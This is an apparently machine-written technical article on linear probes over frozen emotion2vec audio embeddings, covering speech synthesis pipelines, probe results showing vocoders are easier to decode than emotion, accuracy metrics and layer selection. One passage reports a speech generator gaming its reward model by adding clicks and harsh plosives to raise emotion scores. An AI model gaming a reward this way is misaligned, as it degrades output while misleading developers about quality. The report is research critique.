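# Linear probes on frozen audio embeddings: detecting synthesis, vocoder and emotion, and what their accuracy shows

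## Synthetic speech, frozen embeddings and linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the output of a larger neural network to test what information that output contains. In speech research the larger network is often an encoder, which converts an audio clip into a list of numbers called an embedding. If a probe can predict from the embedding alone whether a speaker sounds angry or sad, the embedding contains information about emotion in a form that a simple rule can use. The same test works for properties that nobody wanted in the embedding, such as which program synthesised the clip.

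Synthetic speech has made those unwanted properties a practical problem. Developers of expressive speech generators often measure their progress with emotion recognition networks trained on human recordings. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the embeddings of one popular emotion encoder. The probes identified which software component had generated a clip's waveform almost perfectly, but they identified the emotion much less reliably.

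### From a sentence to a waveform

*CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source generator from Alibaba that produces speech in three stages. Suppose a user wants to generate a three-second clip of an angry voice saying "The parcel came back again".

First, a language model like those behind chatbots converts the text into speech tokens, 25 for every second of sound, or 75 for this clip. Each token is one of 6,561 whole numbers and represents 40 milliseconds of speech. These numbers come from a rounding step in the middle of a separate speech recognition network. All the information that network needed for transcription had to pass through the rounding, but much of the rest was lost. Du and colleagues checked this by training a speaker classifier on the representation before and after rounding, and found that it did not converge on the rounded version.

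Flow matching then turns the tokens into a mel-spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment. CosyVoice 2 uses 50 columns a second, so 150 for this clip. During training the flow-matching network receives a blend of pure noise x₀ and a real spectrogram x₁,

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1,

and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ that leads from one to the other. At synthesis it starts from noise alone and takes ten steps in the predicted directions. The tokens steer those steps, together with a reference recording and a vector that describes the speaker, and this is where the timbre of the voice enters.

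A mel-spectrogram lacks phase, the position of each wave within its cycle, and a waveform can't be produced without it. The vocoder, the last stage, supplies the phase and computes 72,000 samples from the 150 columns, 480 for each column.

Many current generators share this layout. *IndexTTS2* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same stages with the BigVGANv2 vocoder. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also keeps them, and its system ranked first in July 2026 on a public leaderboard of blind listening comparisons. *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tokens with continuous vectors that can hold up to 11.1 kilobits per second, against 0.32 for the tokens of CosyVoice 3, but still finishes with flow matching and a vocoder. Spark-TTS departs from this layout by decoding its tokens directly into sound, and F5-TTS does so by having no token-predicting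 language model.

The anger in the example comes mostly from the language model. In CosyVoice 2, that model imitates the accent, prosody, emotion and style of a reference recording. In IndexTTS 2, Zhou and colleagues add an emotion vector to the language model's input. The flow-matching stage also receives reference audio, so it may contribute some expression too. Generated speech often has too little expression. Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *HPRO* that ordinary training pulls a generator towards an average delivery and flattens the prosody.

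Any stage of speech synthesis can introduce artefacts, audible or not. Language models sometimes repeat themselves or fail to stop. Zhou and colleagues report slurring, especially in emotional speech, and pass extra information from the language model to the spectrogram stage to counter it. Vocoders also add artefacts. Xiang and colleagues mention stripe-like patterns at high frequencies, and a mismatch between the clean spectrograms used to train a vocoder and the imperfect ones it receives in use.

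Researchers can isolate a vocoder's effects by passing a real recording's spectrogram through it, without the earlier stages of speech synthesis. This procedure is called copy synthesis. When Du and colleaguesList scores for human recordings processed this way, the transcription error on the Chinese test set barely changes, from 1.26 to 1.27 per cent, but the similarity to the speaker's reference recording, as scored by a speaker recognition network, falls from 0.755 to 0.720. So a vocoder can leave the words intact and still change the output of a network that is supposed to respond to the voice.

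### From a waveform to one embedding

The finished clip goes into an encoder. *emotion2vec* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the one that speech synthesis researchers use most for emotion. It accepts audio at 16,000 samples a second, so resampling reduces the clip from 72,000 samples to 48,000 and removes all frequencies above 8,000 hertz. A probe on emotion2vec embeddings can therefore detect only vocoder traces below that limit.

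A stack of convolutions condenses the samples into 50 frames a second. Twelve Transformer layers, which let each frame draw on the others, then turn every frame into a vector of 768 numbers. The clip has become about 150 vectors, h₁ to h_T. To get one embedding for the whole clip, researchers usually take the mean over time:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Averaging the frames gives 768 numbers whether the clip lasts one second or ten. A trace that shifts all 150 frames by some amount shifts the mean by the same amount, while an outburst that shifts only 30 of them by that amount shifts the mean by a fifth as much. The Transformer layers reduce this difference because they spread information among the frames. Averaging still preserves constant features better than brief ones, and a vocoder's trace is more likely than an emotion to stay constant throughout a clip.

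Ma and colleagues gave emotion2vec no emotion labels during this pretraining. They started from data2vec 2.0, an encoder that had learned from 960 hours of read English, and set up two copies of it, a teacher and a student. The teacher processes the whole clip. The student gets the same clip with many short stretches masked out and learns to reproduce the teacher's output. At each masked frame it must match the average of the teacher's top eight layers, and a few extra vectors in the student must match the teacher's average over the entire clip. Both errors are squared differences and count equally. After every step the teacher moves a very small way towards the student:

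teacher ← τ·teacher + (1 − τ)·student, with τ rising from 0.999 to 0.99999.

This procedure is a form of distillation, the general term for training one network to reproduce the output of another.

The recordings were 262 hours of emotionally rich English speech from acted scenes, episodes of *Friends*, YouTube videos and podcasts. Emotion entered the training only through this choice of recordings. Ge and colleagues note that none of the speech was synthetic. The objective rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps it fill in the missing frames. Nothing in the objective trains it to discard the sound of a microphone or a room, or of a vocoder when it later processes synthetic speech.

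The emotional recordings helped moderately. On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues that Ma and colleagues sorted into four emotions, a small classifier reached 68.58 per cent accuracy with data2vec 2.0 and 71.79 per cent with emotion2vec. The same training method reached only 61.34 per cent when it did not start from data2vec 2.0.

### Linear probes, balanced accuracy and chance

An encoder is frozen when researchers leave its weights unchanged while they train another model on its output. A linear probe is about the simplest model they can use. For each possible answer, it multiplies each of the embedding's 768 numbers by its own weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score. It picks the answer with the highest score. Training changes only the probe's weights and constants, which total 3,076 for four emotions. Researchers then test the probe on clips it did not train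 on, and they call the property decodable if the probe does clearly better than guessing. The classifier of Ma and colleagues has two layers with a nonlinear step between them and some 200,000 adjustable numbers, so it is not strictly a linear probe, although they describe it as linear.

The method came to speech from work on images. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed it in 2016 in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier on each of many layers in an image recognition network, without altering the network, and found that the image classes were easier to separate in deeper layers.

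Ge and colleagues probed for four labels: authenticity (human or synthetic), the vocoder software, the generator software, and the emotion the speaker expresses. For an angry clip from IndexTTS 2, the labels would be synthetic, BigVGAN, IndexTTS 2 and angry. Emotion is the target concept, the property that the embedding is meant to represent. The others are nuisance factors, and they overlap, since the generator usually determines the vocoder. Vocoder names also need care. Ge and colleagues give HiFi-GAN as the vocoder of CosyVoice 2, whereas *FunAudioLLM* (2024) describes the original CosyVoice's vocoder as based on HiFTNet, a different design.

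Plain accuracy can overstate how well a probe performs when one class is much larger than the other. If a test set holds 90 synthetic clips and 10 human ones, a probe that labels every clip synthetic scores 90 per cent without distinguishing between them. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, here 100 and 0 per cent, which gives 50 per cent. A better probe might label 81 of the synthetic clips and 7 of the human ones correctly. Its plain accuracy is only 88 per cent, but its balanced accuracy is (90 + 70) / 2 = 80 per cent.

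The chance level is the expected score from guessing without using the clip. For balanced accuracy with K classes it is 1/K, even if the guesses favour some classes. A guesser who names class k with probability p_k gets that share of class k right, and since the probabilities add up to 1, their average is 1/K. Chance is therefore 50 per cent for real versus synthetic speech and 14.3 per cent for seven emotions. A balanced accuracy of 60 per cent would be poor for the first task and fairly good for the second, so scores for different labels are not directly comparable.

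Plain and balanced accuracy can differ greatly on real data. MELD, the collection of *Friends* dialogues, has seven emotions in very unequal numbers. Ma and colleagues, who call balanced accuracy "unweighted accuracy", tested WavLM, a general-purpose speech encoder, on MELD and got 46.95 per cent plain accuracy but 16.34 per cent balanced accuracy, barely above chance. With emotion2vec, they got 51.88 per cent plain and 28.03 per cent balanced accuracy.

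### Emotion recognition as metric and reward

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers use speech emotion recognition (SER) models instead. One method is to synthesise clips with a requested emotion and count how often a classifier identifies that emotion. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) uses this method with 100 clips per emotion. Its classifier is emotion2vec-plus-large, a version of emotion2vec fine-tuned to classify emotions.

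Developers can also compare embeddings directly, without a classifier. They compute the cosine of the angle between the embedding a of an emotional reference recording and the embedding b of the synthetic clip, as a·b / (|a||b|). The cosine equals 1 when both embeddings point the same way. *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the field's de facto metric, but in the paper's tests it predicted listeners' perceptions poorly.

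A vocoder's trace could distort the measured similarity between synthetic speech and a human reference. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for anger and the second for the vocoder's trace, and the human reference is (1, 0). A fully angry clip with a strong vocoder trace, (1, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the reference. A clip with half the anger and a weaker trace, (0.5, 0.2), scores 0.93, so a developer who trusts the metric would wrongly choose the system that expresses less anger.

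Researchers also use SER models to train speech generators. In reinforcement learning, a generator produces clips, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. *EMORL-TTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +5 when an emotion2vec-based classifier predicts the requested emotion and −1 when it does not. Nie and colleagues train their reward model to match emotion2vec's probabilities for each emotion. A biased reward changes the generator itself, while someone may later correct the wrong ranking that a biased metric produces.

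Li and colleagues also evaluated their generator with an emotion2vec classifier, which would have been circular on its own, but they tested it with 30 listeners as well. The listeners recognised the intended emotion 89 per cent of the time, up from 76 per cent before reinforcement learning, so the reward had improved the expression itself. For other systems in the same study, the classifier and listeners disagreed. The classifier recognised 56 per cent of CosyVoice 2's angry clips as angry, and the listeners 23 per cent; for surprise, the figures were 44 and 65 per cent. Each listener judged only 100 clips, so the figures for a single emotion are rough, but the small sample alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 33 points.

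Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, found that their speech generator exploited its reward model. It learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh plosives, which raised the emotion score but made the speech worse. Listeners rated its naturalness at 3.61 out of 5, against 3.72 after ordinary fine-tuning. The margins of error overlap, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the clicks. Naturalness rose to 3.81 with a reward model that Wang and colleagues had made more robust to this exploitation. The exploited reward model was not emotion2vec, but it had the weakness at issue, which is responding to acoustic detail that conveys no emotion.

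Of the studies here, a comparison of five generators by Nie and colleagues comes closest to testing the vocoder. IndexTTS 2 received the highest listener rating for emotion, 3.69 out of 5, though the ratings were close. It also had the lowest emotion similarity, 0.526, against 0.613 for CosyVoice 2. Nie and colleagues attribute the low similarity to an intense but stereotyped delivery, and they may be right. But the two systems also use different vocoders, and a developer cannot tell from a similarity computed on the finished waveforms whether the delivery or the vocoder lowered the score.

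## Four probes on the same emotion embeddings

Ge and colleagues turned to probes after their emotion classifier failed on synthetic speech. They had trained the classifier, which uses emotion2vec, on about 40,000 labelled human clips. It recognised the emotion in 99.64 per cent of human clips from the Toronto Emotional Speech Set (TESS) but in 15.31 per cent of synthetic ones, close to the 14.3 per cent expected by chance with seven emotions.

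The test was probably small. A score of 15.31 per cent fits 30 correct answers out of 196 clips, and the paper's percentages for other classifiers on synthetic TESS speech also correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 196. With 196 clips, the margin of error would be about five points either way, far too little to explain a drop of 84 points.

The human clips in TESS are also easy to classify. Two actresses recorded 200 words in the phrase "Say the word ...", each in seven emotions, so the clips used to train a classifier have the same voices and phrase as the rest. In a separate experiment in the same paper, emotion recognition accuracy was 83.93 per cent on human TESS clips and about 50 per cent on clips from CosyVoice 2. The gap between human and synthetic speech is large in both experiments, but its size depends on the classifier and the clips.

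### Weak emotion, scarce data and different words

Ge and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the synthetic clips didn't express the emotion. The first replies from Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice, two language models that converse in speech, had too little emotion, so the team asked them to repeat the answer in, for example, a clearly angry tone. The emotion became more pronounced in the second or third reply.

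Four graduate students from the research group then listened to all the synthetic clips. They saw each clip's intended emotion and answered yes only if the clip expressed it clearly and strongly. Their instructions listed cues for each emotion, such as a tense voice and strong stress for anger, or a slow pace and falling intonation for sadness. The team discarded the clips that did not pass.

A weakness of this filter is that the annotators knew the intended emotion. Agreeing that a clip sounds fearful is easier than naming fear without a hint, so some clips may have passed that other listeners would have labelled differently. Li and colleagues had listeners identify the emotion themselves, and those listeners missed the anger in most of CosyVoice 2's angry clips.

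Two other results suggest that weak expression is only part of the explanation. Ge and colleagues found no strong positive correlation between the share of a generator's clips that annotators found clearly emotional and emotion2vec's accuracy on that generator. If weak expression caused most of the errors, accuracy should have been higher for the more expressive generators. In the CosyVoice 2 experiment, accuracy before filtering was 34.57 per cent even when the generator received the original human clip as its reference. Filtering raised it to about 50 per cent, which is roughly a third of the way to the 83.93 per cent for human speech.

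A shortage of synthetic training data is another possible cause, since filtering left only about 4,000 labelled synthetic clips, a tenth of the human total. More clips of the same kind probably would not have solved the problem, although a more varied set might have. A classifier trained on both human and synthetic speech did well on new synthetic clips only when they derived from the same collections of recordings as its synthetic training clips. It did poorly on synthetic versions of another collection, even when they came from generators it had trained on.

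The wording of the clips explains little of the gap on TESS. Ge and colleagues transcribed the human recordings and synthesised speech from the transcripts, so the human and synthetic clips had the same words, apart from transcription errors. TESS also pairs every word with every emotion, so the text gives no clue to the emotion.

Wording matters more for speech language models, which Ge and colleagues tested as emotion classifiers alongside emotion2vec. These models tended to infer emotion from the meaning of the words and neglect the tone of voice. The team tried a prompt with instructions to ignore the text completely and not to answer "neutral" when uncertain. Relying on the meaning of the words is a different failure from emotion2vec's, since that model gets only the audio and has no language model to interpret a transcript.

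Ge and colleagues also found the reverse failure, in which models trained on synthetic speech did poorly on human speech. This suggests that the two kinds of speech occupy different regions of the embedding space. If synthetic speech were only less expressive, a classifier trained on its faint anger should, if anything, find an actor's stronger anger easier to recognise. The reverse failure is less conclusive than the original one, though, because the synthetic training set was much smaller.

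### A map of the embeddings

To examine the embeddings directly, Ge and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008 for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat map. For each clip i, t-SNE converts the distances from its embedding e_i to all the other embeddings into probabilities:

p(j|i) ∝ exp(−|e_i − e_j|² / 2σ_i²)

The probability is high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant clips. The width σ_i is smaller where the embeddings are crowded. The method gives every clip a point y_i on the map and computes a second set of probabilities, proportional to 1 / (1 + |y_i − y_j|²), from the distances between points. It then moves the points to make the two sets match as closely as possible. Clips that are neighbours in the embedding space usually stay neighbours on the map, but the size of a cluster and its distance from other clusters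 mean little.

Ge and colleagues used the labels only to colour the map after the points were placed, once for human and synthetic speech, once for the vocoder and once for the emotion. Some synthetic clips formed outlying clusters that matched the generator, and these clusters contained all the emotions. Ge and colleagues therefore called the offsets "model-specific rather than emotion-related". They inferred that differences between generators probably influence any classifier trained on these embeddings and make the emotion harder to extract.

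Such an offset could explain accuracy near chance. Suppose a generator adds the same vector d to the embedding of every clip. If a linear classifier has weights w_k for emotion k, the offset adds w_k·d to that emotion's score for every clip. If this addition is much larger for sadness than for the other emotions, the classifier labels every clip sad, and its accuracy is exactly at chance when the emotions are equally common.

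An offset is harmless if w_k·d is the same for every emotion k, because all the scores then change by the same amount and the predicted emotion stays the same, however far the cluster has moved. You can't distinguish harmful offsets from harmless ones on a t-SNE map, because it reflects the distances between embeddings and not the classifier's weights.

Tsai and colleagues found that emotion has little influence on distances between emotion2vec embeddings even in human speech, so a mixture of emotions within each cluster doesn't show that synthesis destroyed the emotional information. They tested whether a clip was more similar to another clip with the same emotion than to one with a different emotion, which guessing would get right half the time. They first subtracted the dataset's average embedding from each clip's embedding, because the cosine similarities otherwise all lay between 0.92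 and 0.98.

On CREMA-D, a collection of short sentences that actors read in different emotions, the result depended heavily on what else the clips had in common:

| What the clips shared | Same-emotion clip more similar (%) |
|---|---|
| Speaker and sentence the same in all three clips | 63.08 |
| Sentence the same in all three; only the different-emotion clip shared the reference's speaker | 43.94 |
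| Speaker the same in all three; only the different-emotion clip shared the reference's sentence | 3.38 |

In the last test, two clips of the same sentence almost always had more similar embeddings than two clips with the same emotion. The embeddings may still contain the emotion, because cosine similarity weights all 768 numbers equally, while a trained probe can give most of the weight to the few combinations that vary with emotion.

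*EmoInstruct-TTS* (2026) also presents t-SNE maps in which emotion2vec embeddings of different emotions overlap strongly and show little visible order by intensity. The overlap is less surprising there because the comparison covers 27 emotion categories, many of which are bound to sound alike. The maps also include Emotion2embed, an alternative embedding that forms more compact clusters, so emotion can organise an embedding space more clearly than it does in emotion2vec.

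### The four probes and their scores

After making the map, Ge and colleagues used four linear probes, because a probe can find information that a map doesn't show. They assembled a dataset balanced across emotion labels and generators, computed embeddings with a frozen emotion2vec encoder, and trained the probes to predict authenticity, vocoder, generator and emotion.

The balance matters because a probe for one label could otherwise score well by detecting the other. If most of the angry clips came from IndexTTS 2, for example, a probe could score well on anger by detecting that generator. Having the same number of clips for every combination of emotion and generator would prevent this, but having equal totals for each emotion and each generator would not. The phrase "balanced across emotion labels and synthesis models" could describe either arrangement.

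Ge and colleagues give two scores for each probe:

| Label | Balanced accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 99.81 | 99.81 |
| Vocoder | 96.25 | 96.25 |
| Generator | 75.01 | 76.74 |
| Emotion | 59.86 | 59.19 |

Macro-F1 penalizes false alarms more directly than balanced accuracy does. For each class, precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall R is the share of the class's clips that the probe finds. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is its average over the classes. A probe that labels too many clips as a rare class can keep a high balanced accuracy while its macro-F1 falls. Here the two measures differ by less than two points, so false alarms of this kind do not explain the ranking.

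Averaged over the classes, the authenticity probe misclassified about one clip in 500 and the vocoder probe one in 27. The generator probe was wrong on a quarter of clips and the emotion probe on two in five. The emotion probe still did far better than chance, if it chose among the seven emotions that the paper uses elsewhere. Emotion can be decoded from these embeddings, but much less reliably than authenticity or the vocoder.

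The vocoder and generator scores probably differ because some generators share a vocoder. Some in this dataset must, because if each generator had its own vocoder, the two probes would have the same task. The embeddings identify the vocoder so well that a probe should rarely confuse generators with different vocoders, so most of the generator probe's errors were probably between generators that share one.

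The vocoder score does not show that the vocoder itself left a detectable trace, because a probe can also predict the vocoder's name from patterns that the generator's language model and flow-matching stage leave in its clips. If only one or two generators in the dataset used BigVGAN, for example, the probe could predict that label by recognising those generators. This possibility is important because the paper, using a stage-by-stage test, attributes most of the loss in emotion recognition to predicting speech tokens and very little to the vocoder.

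Ge and colleagues conclude from the probe results that the embeddings "capture more synthesis-specific patterns". They therefore tried to reshape the embedding space with adversarial training, to separate synthesis artefacts from emotional features. More broadly, they argue that current SER models often rely on "non-robust shortcuts" instead of the fundamental features of emotion.

The scores show that a linear probe can predict the vocoder more reliably than the emotion, but they don't measure how much of the embedding each property takes up. The four tasks differ in difficulty as well as in their number of classes. A vocoder label records which vocoder produced the clip, and it is correct unless there was a clerical mistake. An emotion label records what an actor or a generator was supposed to express, or what annotators heard, and people often disagree about emotion. Even with a perfect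 encoder, an emotion probe would therefore make errors that a vocoder probe would not.

The shortcut conclusion also goes beyond what the probes show, which is that the embeddings contain information about the generator. An emotion classifier may or may not use that information. The classifier's failure on synthetic speech is better evidence of a shortcut because it shows how the classifier behaves.

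### Missing details of the probes

The preprint describes the probe experiment in a few lines and omits the number of classes per label, the number of clips, the train/test split, the encoder layer, and how frames were pooled into one embedding. It also does not include an emotion probe trained on human speech alone.

The checklist that Ge and colleagues filed with the version in the 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics has no further information on these points. They answered its questions about sample counts, data splits and hyperparameters with the same sentence, "Code and data have been released."

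The released data do not fill the gap. *Synthesis SER*, published for the paper by the user ak0255 on the sharing site Hugging Face, contains 21,494 synthetic clips, of which 12,397 derive from TESS and only 12 from RAVDESS, another collection of acted speech. The total is about five times the 4,000 clips reported in the paper after filtering, and the dataset's description does not explain the difference. The clips are in training and test folders, with a file that lists each clip's emotion and location, but the description doesn't mention a probe dataset.

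All of these clips come from CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio, but the probe data must have included at least one other generator. If there were only these two and they had different vocoders, the vocoder and generator labels would coincide, and the two probes should score about the same. If they shared a vocoder, the vocoder probe could only separate human from synthetic speech, and its score should match the authenticity score. The results fit neither pattern.

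The authenticity score also gives a rough minimum size for the test set. If the score comes from a single test, at least one of the two classes must have contained more than 250 test clips, because one error in a smaller class would have brought the balanced accuracy below 99.81 per cent. The score does not show how many clips the probes were trained on, which matters more for a difficult label such as emotion than for an easy one.

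Without the class counts, it is hard to judge how far each score is above chance. Human recordings have no vocoder or generator, so Ge and colleagues may have left them out of those two probes or given them their own class. A human class would raise both averages, since the authenticity probe easily separates human clips from synthetic ones.

How the clips were split into training and test sets could affect all four scores. Several generators may have produced the same sentence in a copy of the same voice. If some of those versions were in the training set and others in the test set, the probes were tested on voices and sentences that were also in their training data. A stricter split would keep all versions of a recording in the same set.

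The choice of layer and the method of combining frames could change the ranking. Tsai and colleagues averaged the frames of the last layer, which is common practice. When they compared layers, speaker and wording interfered with emotion similarity at every depth, and emotion similarity agreed less with listeners in the deep layers. A probe on a middle layer might therefore recover more emotion. Combining frames in a way that gives brief outbursts more weight than averaging does might also help.

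The most serious omission is an emotion probe on human speech. If such a probe, with the same emotions and the same number of clips, reached 62 per cent, the 59.86 per cent would reflect how hard it is to read emotion from emotion2vec at all, and synthetic speech would have lowered accuracy by about two points. If it reached 85 per cent, synthetic speech would account for a loss of 25 points. We can't tell from published results on human speech which is closer, because they vary so much between datasets. Ma and colleagues' balanced accuracy with emotion2vec was low on MELD, while the classifier that Ge and colleagues trained on human speech made almost no errors on TESS.

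## Fitting a linear probe and reading its score

Fitting a linear probe means choosing how to combine the frames, how to scale the resulting features, how strongly to regularize the weights and which encoder layer to use. Ge and colleagues do not report most of these choices, and the choice of layer alone can change a score by tens of points.

### From frames to a score

The researcher first divides the clips into a training set for fitting the probe, a development set for choosing its settings and a test set for the final score, ideally with no speaker in more than one set.

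Pooling then combines the encoder's frames into one embedding, usually by averaging them, which discards the variation within the clip. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Beheshti, Rostami and Chen, 2026) keeps some of that variation by computing the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of each dimension over time. An encoder with 1,024 dimensions therefore gives 4,096 numbers per clip. The maximum can register an outburst that an average would dilute, but a probe with four times as many inputs needs more training clips.

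Standardisation puts all dimensions on the same scale:

z_j = (e_j − m_j) / s_j

Here m_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of dimension j over the training clips only, and the researcher uses the same values for the development and test clips. Computing them from all the clips would leak information about the test set into training and make the result for one clip depend on the others. Hurt and Yang (2026), in *Which Layer to Trust?*, found a similar dependence in the standard software for XEUS, a speech encoder trained on more than 4,000 languages. The software standardises the waveforms of a whole batch together, so a clip's score changes with the other clips in the batch. Standardising each clip separately changed error rates by 0.15 to 1.4 percentage points.

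Most probes use logistic regression, which converts the scores for the K classes into probabilities:

p_k(z) = exp(w_k·z + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·z + b_j)

Training finds the weights w_k and constants b_k that minimise

−(1/n) Σ_i log p_{y_i}(z_i) + λ Σ_k |w_k|²

where y_i is the correct label of clip i. The sum over clips is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. The sum over classes is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Without it, a probe with 768 inputs can fit accidents of the training set.

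Ridge regression is a faster alternative with the same kind of penalty. It codes the correct class as 1 and the others as −1, and then minimises the squared error. The solution is exact,

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

where Z holds the standardised embeddings, one clip per row, and Y holds the codes after subtracting their averages. Speed matters because the researcher has to repeat the fit for every layer and every candidate λ. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, tried nine penalties from 0.001 to 100,000 and chose among them by cross-validation, which fits the probe on most of the training data, scores it on the rest, and rotates the parts.

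Once the settings are final, the researcher scores the probe on the test set. For an accuracy of a on n test clips, the margin of error is about 2·√(a(1 − a)/n). A probe that scores 60 per cent on 200 clips has a margin of about seven percentage points. The true margin is wider when many clips come from the same few speakers, because the probe tends to get clips from the same speaker right or wrong together.

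### How much the layer changes the answer

Shen and colleagues probed every layer of wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech encoder, for the speaker and for the phone, meaning the individual speech sound. They used single frames of read English instead of averaged clips. Some of their balanced accuracies were:

| Layer | Speaker (%) | Phone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input to the Transformer) | 43.7 | 39.9 |
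| 3 | 70.4 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| 9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| 12 (last) | 94.5 | 46.3 |

The phone is more decodable than the speaker at layer 6, but the speaker is about twice as decodable as the phone at the last layer, so probing only the last layer would miss this reversal. The 36-point gap between vocoder and emotion in emotion2vec could also be much smaller or larger at another layer.

Probe accuracy for emotion tends to peak at a different layer than accuracy for simpler properties of sound. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) compared 11 encoders, averaging the frames of each layer. Pitch was most decodable at layer 0 or 1 in every encoder. The best layer for emotion was usually near the middle, such as layer 6 of 12 in the basic version of WavLM and layer 11 of 24 in the large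 one. The probes had a hidden layer of 500 units, so a linear probe might do best at a different layer. The test set had only 200 clips, too few to tell neighbouring layers apart.

Choosing the layer by its test score would inflate the reported accuracy. For example, if 12 layers each had a true accuracy of 60 per cent and made independent errors on a test set of 200 clips, the best layer would score about 66 per cent on average. In practice the layers share many errors, so the bias is smaller, but choosing the layer on the development set avoids it.

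A development set can still lead to a poor choice of layer if it resembles the training data too closely. Hurt and Yang trained a separate detector for synthetic singing on each layer of XEUS and measured its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal. On synthesis methods absent from training, the EER was 16.9 per cent at layer 1, 7.5 per cent at layer 10 and 9.5 per cent at layer 19, the last.

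The development set contained only methods from the training set, and its EER barely differed between the middle layers. From layer 3 to layer 12, the development EER stayed between 1.23 and 1.65 per cent, while the test EER ranged from 7.50 to 15.10 per cent. Choosing by development EER would have selected layer 8, which was 2.3 points worse than layer 10 on the test set. For XLS-R, an encoder trained on 128 languages, it would have selected a layer 4.1 points worse than the best. A learned weighted mixture of all XEUS layers had an EER of 8.84 per cent, so it didn't solve the problem. These detectors used more elaborate pooling than a linear probe, but choosing a layer for a probe is just as difficult.

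Beheshti and colleagues ranked the layers within each of three encoders that share a 24-layer design, using average balanced accuracy on six datasets, five of them from different sources than the training data. The best four layers were 6, 7, 17 and 19 in XLS-R, 7 to 10 in the large WavLM, and 14, 17, 20 and 21 in XLSR-53, a predecessor of XLS-R. The best layers in one encoder are evidently a poor guide to the best layers in another.

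With a badly chosen set of XLS-R layers, the neural detector built by Beheshti and colleagues had an EER of 0.39 per cent on the development set and an average of 25.28 per cent across the five outside datasets. With the layers from the ranking, the average was 4.59 per cent. This comparison somewhat favours the ranked layers, because the ranking used the same outside datasets as the final test. The bias is probably small, since layers 6 and 19 stayed in the top four whichever dataset the researchers left out of the ranking.

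They ranked the layers with boosted decision trees, a nonlinear method, because logistic regression had scored close to chance in preliminary tests on the outside datasets. A linear probe's score therefore depends on the layer, the pooling method and the kind of data.

### Why a minor factor can be easy to decode

A simple model of two classes shows why a property can have a high score without making up much of the embedding.

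Suppose that the embeddings of human and synthetic clips form two Gaussian clouds, with the same shape but different centres, μ₀ and μ₁. The covariance matrix Σ describes the shape, and the two classes are equally common. As *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) sets out, the best possible classifier is then linear. Its weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), its threshold lies halfway between the centres, and its accuracy is

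Φ(D/2), with D = √((μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. D is the Mahalanobis distance, the gap between the class centres in units of the spread within the classes.

The formula follows from the distribution of the score w·e that the weights give each embedding. Within each class, the score has variance wᵀΣw = D², so its standard deviation is D. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·(μ₁ − μ₀), which also equals D². The threshold is midway between these averages, so each is D²/2, or D/2 standard deviations, from it, and a share Φ(D/2) of the clips falls on the correct side.

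In an embedding with 768 independent dimensions, one dimension might have class means 0.58 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, while the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1 and the same distribution in both classes. Then D = 0.58 / 0.1 = 5.8, and the best linear accuracy is Φ(2.9), or 99.81 per cent, which happens to equal Ge and colleagues' score for authenticity.

The difference between the classes nevertheless accounts for almost none of the variance. Each class mean is 0.29 from the midpoint, so the difference adds 0.29² = 0.084 to the variance of that dimension. The total variance is 767 + 0.01 + 0.084, or about 767.09, so authenticity explains 0.011 per cent of it.

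If the same gap of 0.58 were in one of the wide dimensions, it would explain the same share of the variance, but accuracy would fall to Φ(0.29), or 61.4 per cent. A gap of 2 in a wide dimension would explain 0.13 per cent of the variance, about twelve times as much as the gap in the narrow dimension, but accuracy would still be only 84.1 per cent. One property can therefore explain more of an embedding's variance than another and still be harder to decode.

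A vocoder's trace may resemble the gap in the narrow dimension. The same software processes every vocoded clip, so its effect could be small but consistent. Anger varies with the speaker, the sentence and the intensity, so its effect could be large on average but vary widely between clips. The model only shows that this is possible. Real embeddings aren't exactly Gaussian, and a probe's accuracy doesn't determine the share of variance.

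A trace can also be spread across many dimensions. If the dimensions are independent, D² is the sum of (gap/spread)² over all of them, so small gaps add up. For example, if all 768 dimensions had a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 0.2, any single dimension would give an accuracy of 54 per cent, but a probe that combined them could reach 99.7 per cent, even though the factor would explain only about 1 per cent of the variance.

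Before standardisation, the best weight on the narrow dimension is 0.58 / 0.1² = 58, which a strong penalty would prevent the probe from using. Standardising stretches the dimension about threefold and reduces the best weight to 18. D stays at 5.8 because the gap and the spread grow in proportion, but the factor's share of the total variance rises from 0.011 to 0.12 per cent. The share of an embedding's variance that a factor explains therefore depends on the scaling.

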